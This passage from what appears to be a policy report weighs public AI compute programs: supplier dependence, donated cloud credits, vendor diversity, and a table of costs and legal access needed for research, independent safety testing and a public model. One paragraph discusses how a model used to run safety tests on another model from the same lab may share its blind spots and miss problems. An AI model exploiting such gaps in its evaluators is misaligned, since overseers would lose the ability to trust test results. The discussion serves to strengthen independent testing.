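A public program's lag behind the frontier does the least harm to research on how models work and to public services. It does the most harm to defense against cyberattacks, where a few months' lead could let an attacker find holes that defenders' models miss, and to attempts to judge how close a lab is to a dangerous system. A right to test the lab's own model helps more with that judgment than any number of chips a public program can afford.

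### Whether public compute subsidizes the companies it should check

AI Now Institute's old objection, that public programs enrich the companies they are supposed to balance, applies differently to each kind of payment.

Public programs buy chips from companies such as Nvidia and AMD, which also supply the labs. These purchases hardly affect the suppliers. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips were about 0.03 percent of the AI capacity probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. A boycott by public programs would hurt their own researchers far more than it would hurt Nvidia.

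Cloud contracts are a bigger problem because Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own a frontier lab or have close ties to one, and a public program has to keep paying them for as long as it rents their compute.

**Donated credits** cost the public nothing but give the donor influence, as they do in NAIRR. The UK government's Alignment Project, which funds work on keeping AI under control, offered researchers up to £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services. That is a small sum for Amazon but valuable to researchers whose grants are capped at £1 million. Amazon also supplies Anthropic, whose models these researchers may want to criticize.

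A tester can also depend on a lab for the model that runs its tests. When Souly and colleagues tested the Opus 4.5 snapshot, they ran the simulations with another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it did best in their early trials. If the two models shared a blind spot, the test could miss it. An open-weight model on public chips could repeat part of the test as a check, even if it ran the simulations less well.

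Owning the machines is the best way to avoid depending on cloud companies. The public pays the supplier once, and no cloud company can turn a user away later. The public still depends on chipmakers, though, because the machines will need replacing in about five years.

Open software makes it easier to change chip suppliers. Code written for one company's chips often needs weeks of work to run well on another's, so a program that may switch has to pay engineers to keep its software portable.

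Governments can also attach conditions to what they buy. A cloud contract could guarantee capacity, forbid the supplier to look at what researchers run, and protect the researchers' right to criticize the supplier's products. A single university has little power to demand such terms, but a government that buys a lab's model for thousands of officials has more, and could use the same contract to require access for government testers.

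Using several vendors limits the damage if one raises prices or withdraws. Britain already buys chips from three vendors, but all three are American. Other countries offer few alternatives, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A second vendor cannot provide access to a closed model. For example, only Anthropic can provide an unreleased version of Claude.

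These measures would make a public program harder to pressure, but some public money would still reach the labs' suppliers. That seems acceptable for research access, but for a testing body it is acceptable only if no supplier can see, delay or veto a test.

### What each goal requires

The rough minimums below come from existing programs or from calculations earlier in the report. For testing, the best example is the AI Security Institute, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also advertises priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing power, but that figure covers entire national programs, including machines not yet built. According to Stan, Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, so a country testing for only one or two dangers could spend less.

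For goal (c), the table assumes a model six months behind the frontier. A government willing to be about two years behind could follow the example of Apertus, which cost perhaps $33 million for staff and 10 million GPU-hours.

| Goal | Need | Minimum | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Research access | Chips | 1,700 H100-equivalents | 300 projects, about the queue for New York's Beta, at 50,000 GPU-hours a year each, the size of NAIRR's model application |
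| | Money | $33 million a year | The five-year CalCompute budget, with everything except staff scaled down to 1,700 H100-equivalents |
| | Staff | 30 | What $7 million a year would pay for at NAIRR's operations center |
| | Legal access | Licenses for open-weight models | Users study open models or train their own |
| (b) Independent testing and safety research | Chips | 430 H100-equivalents | 60 safety projects a year, the number in the Alignment Project's first round, each the size of Hubble; closed models run on the labs' machines |
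| | Money | $95 million a year | AISI's £66 million (about $88 million), plus $7 million to rent the chips at $1.95 an hour |
| | Staff | 100 technical experts | AISI's technical staff |
| | Legal access | A right to test each lab's best internal model, without safeguards, from its first internal use | AISI lost early access in September 2026 because it had no such right |
| (c) A public model six months behind the frontier | Chips | 10 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 | Half of OpenAI's projected capacity in mid-2028, since about half went to research in 2025 |
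| | Money | €70 billion (about $80 billion) for machines alone | The Centre for Future Generations' price per chip, with chips 30 percent more cost-effective each year |
| | Staff | Well over 100 experienced model builders | Apertus listed 102 people, many of them part-time, and trailed by about two years |
| | Legal access | Rights to training data, authority to give one team most of the machine for months, and the testing right in (b) | Apertus had to leave out restricted web pages, NAIRR and AIRR publish no route to a block that large, and only testing can show the distance to a withheld model |
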